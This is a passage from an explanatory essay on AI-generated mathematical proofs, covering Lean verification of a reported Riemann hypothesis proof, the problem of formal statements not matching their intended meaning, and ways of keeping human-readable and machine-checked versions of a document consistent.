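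Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a much shorter proof of the same theorems. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that this shorter proof has a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable edition, meant for people, of about 300,000. Kernels can check either edition, so people can use the readable one without losing any certainty.

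#### What people still have to check

A kernel can check that a proof proves the theorem written in the file, but not that this theorem is the one mathematicians care about. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* (2026) goes through what a person has to read for the Riemann proof: 19 lines of statements and a short list of axioms. In words, the main statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of *s* is one half.

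The zeta function is zero at −2, so the statement would be false without the exception for negative even numbers. The exception for 1 comes from how Lean handles undefined values. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so its mathematics library, Mathlib, assigns a value of about −0.977. If Mathlib had assigned 0 instead, the statement would have been false without this exception, for a reason that has nothing to do with prime numbers.

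The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a simpler example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean omits "positive". Lean counts zero as a natural number, so setting *a*, *b* and *c* to zero makes the statement false. This mistake is fairly safe, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that made the theorem easier than the real one would be more dangerous, because the easier version could still have a valid proof.

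Experts had vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before the proof appeared. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matches that statement exactly. They certified the proof the day after its release.

The statements of other theorems can be much harder to read. Buzzard cites a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. A computer-checked classification of the finite simple groups needs about 5,600 lines of definitions. These include definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification, and when he wrote, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those carefully. In such cases, most of the text people have to check is definitions written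 by an AI system.

#### Why people want an explanation anyway

Most mathematicians want more than certainty that a theorem is true. In September 2026, twenty-five Fields Medal winners signed a declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding and insight. They complain that companies often rush to announce AI solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly or isolate the new ideas.

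DeMillo and Lipton (2026) go further in *The Industrialization of Noise*. They argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing its proof, and that a flood of unread proofs will use up the attention this requires. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher, takes a milder view in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Friedman believes results that Lean has checked, but calls this belief basically an appeal to authority until one has studied the proof. Few people can even run the check on a very large proof. Buzzard had to borrow a 96-core machine to compile an earlier 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

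Others put more weight on reliability. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) values mathematics above all for its consistency and its reliability in support of science, which a formal proof strengthens whether or not anybody enjoys reading it. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied to the declaration in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Nguyen accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but thinks a group of mathematicians can interpret a machine's proof afterwards, as they already do with human proofs too long for one person to absorb.

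The two sides mostly disagree about whether the explanation will follow, and for the Riemann hypothesis that work has only begun. Within two days of the announcement, Rubinstein posted a 265-page working draft in the style of classical number theory, written with the help of three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and two other estimates, then reduces that inequality to 13 further assumptions, none of which it proves outright. The draft is incomplete as a proof for human readers, although the kernels have already accepted the whole argument.

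This gap doesn't harm the theorem. A mistake in the draft might lead readers to misunderstand why the Riemann hypothesis is true, but it would give them no new reason to doubt that it is. The result doesn't depend on people approving the explanation. They only have to approve the theorem's statement, which is short and exact, and the kernel uses the same statement. A medical recommendation or a market analysis has no such statement. A person's approval of the plain version therefore matters, and a mismatch with the version the machine checked can do harm.

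### When the two versions differ

The main objection to separate versions is that the person approves a text the machine didn't check. This can happen even in formal mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers claiming new mathematical results, and 290 came with Lean code. Buzzard reports on Xena that in about 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

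OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard suspects that it published some of the code before finishing it. The 13% rate therefore doesn't show how often a careful translation goes wrong. But a reader who knows only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that a machine has checked its main result.

#### Checking one version against the other

Automatic comparison works well when both versions are in a formal language, as with the two tools that matched the statements of the Riemann hypothesis, but much less well when one version is prose. Yu and Wang deliberately damaged 15 of their records and ran a program that checks each record's structure. It detected every deleted limitation, because other entries still referred to it. It missed all ten wrong numbers and all eight cases of inflated confidence, because those changes left the structure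 valid. They also found a real mistake of this kind in a record prepared by hand, which mismatched the accuracy and privacy figures from a paper on private machine learning.

A record can have a valid structure and still be incomplete. Claude Opus and the smaller Claude Haiku both revised their records until they passed the structural check. An agent then answered 88.6% of the questions correctly using the Opus records, compared with 64.3% using the Haiku records, or 72.9% when Haiku wrote more detailed ones. On one very long engineering book, the agent scored 80% with the Opus record and zero with the Haiku record.

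When the PDF and the record conflict, Yu and Wang's rule is to trust the PDF for numbers and the record for structure, such as the purpose of a citation. The rule helps only if somebody notices the conflict, and an agent that reads only the record won't notice it.

They plan to have a language model compare each record with its source, but haven't tested this. In their small pilot, three models answered 10 questions and supported each claim with a word-for-word quotation. About 97% of the quotations were accurate, but in half the trials the models were quoting the record, so an accurate quotation could still repeat a wrong number from the record.

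#### Having the machine read both versions

A simpler remedy is to run the machine checker on the plain version as well as the dense one. In the imaginary pipeline, the model misses 40% of errors in plain text and the person misses 30%, so an error introduced by the rewriting would go undetected 12% of the time instead of 30%. Ten new errors would leave about one undetected instead of three, and the plain version could contain 25 new errors before the advantage disappeared. This requires a second machine check, but nobody has to compare the two texts.

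Kim and Lee's verifier is a limited check on the version intended for people. It learns to judge whether the final answer is right, so it doesn't count a missing step as a fault. To catch missing steps, a verifier would also need training examples with correct answers but incomplete explanations.

#### Deriving both versions from one record

Yu and Wang, like Bandara and colleagues, want to produce the human and machine versions from a single source. Any error in the source would then appear in both versions, and each reader would have a chance to catch it. The calculation of 9 survivors assumes this. Yu and Wang imagine that researchers will eventually write the structured record first and generate a readable paper whenever a person wants one.

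How well this works depends on what generates the versions. A fixed template can copy a number from the record without changing it. A language model asked to write pleasant prose from the same record can leave out a condition or strengthen a claim, which brings back the original problem. The interactive displays that Zhou and colleagues tested are encouraging because a model made them by filling in fixed templates, and people were better at locating errors in them than in ordinary text. But that experiment didn't include a machine checker with its own version. Yu and Wang created their records from finished PDFs because most of the papers had no recoverable source files, so their experiments didn't test the single-source method.

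A less ambitious option is to link the human version to the machine version step by step. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into 14 components, links each step to the exact Lean source, and marks which parts a kernel has checked separately. A reader who doubts a sentence can look up the corresponding code. A link doesn't guarantee that the sentence describes the code correctly, and most readers probably won't follow many of them.

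| Remedy | Evidence so far | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Match the final answers | Kim and Lee's translator kept 99.8% of them | Missing or altered steps |
| Check the record's structure | Yu and Wang's program caught 15 of 15 deletions | All 18 wrong numbers and inflated claims |
| Match formal statements | Two tools confirmed the Riemann statement | A statement that doesn't mean what people think |
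| Have a model compare the claims | Planned | Unknown |
| Produce both from one source | Proposed for papers and websites | Changes made while writing the prose |
| Link each step to its source | In use for the Riemann proof, with no test on readers | Links that nobody follows |

Until somebody tests the untried remedies, an organisation that uses two versions can measure the mismatch between them. A reviewer who can read the dense version picks random claims from each version and looks for a match in the other. Checking claims from the plain version finds additions and alterations, while checking claims from the dense version finds omissions. If 5% of the claims in a version have no match, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one.
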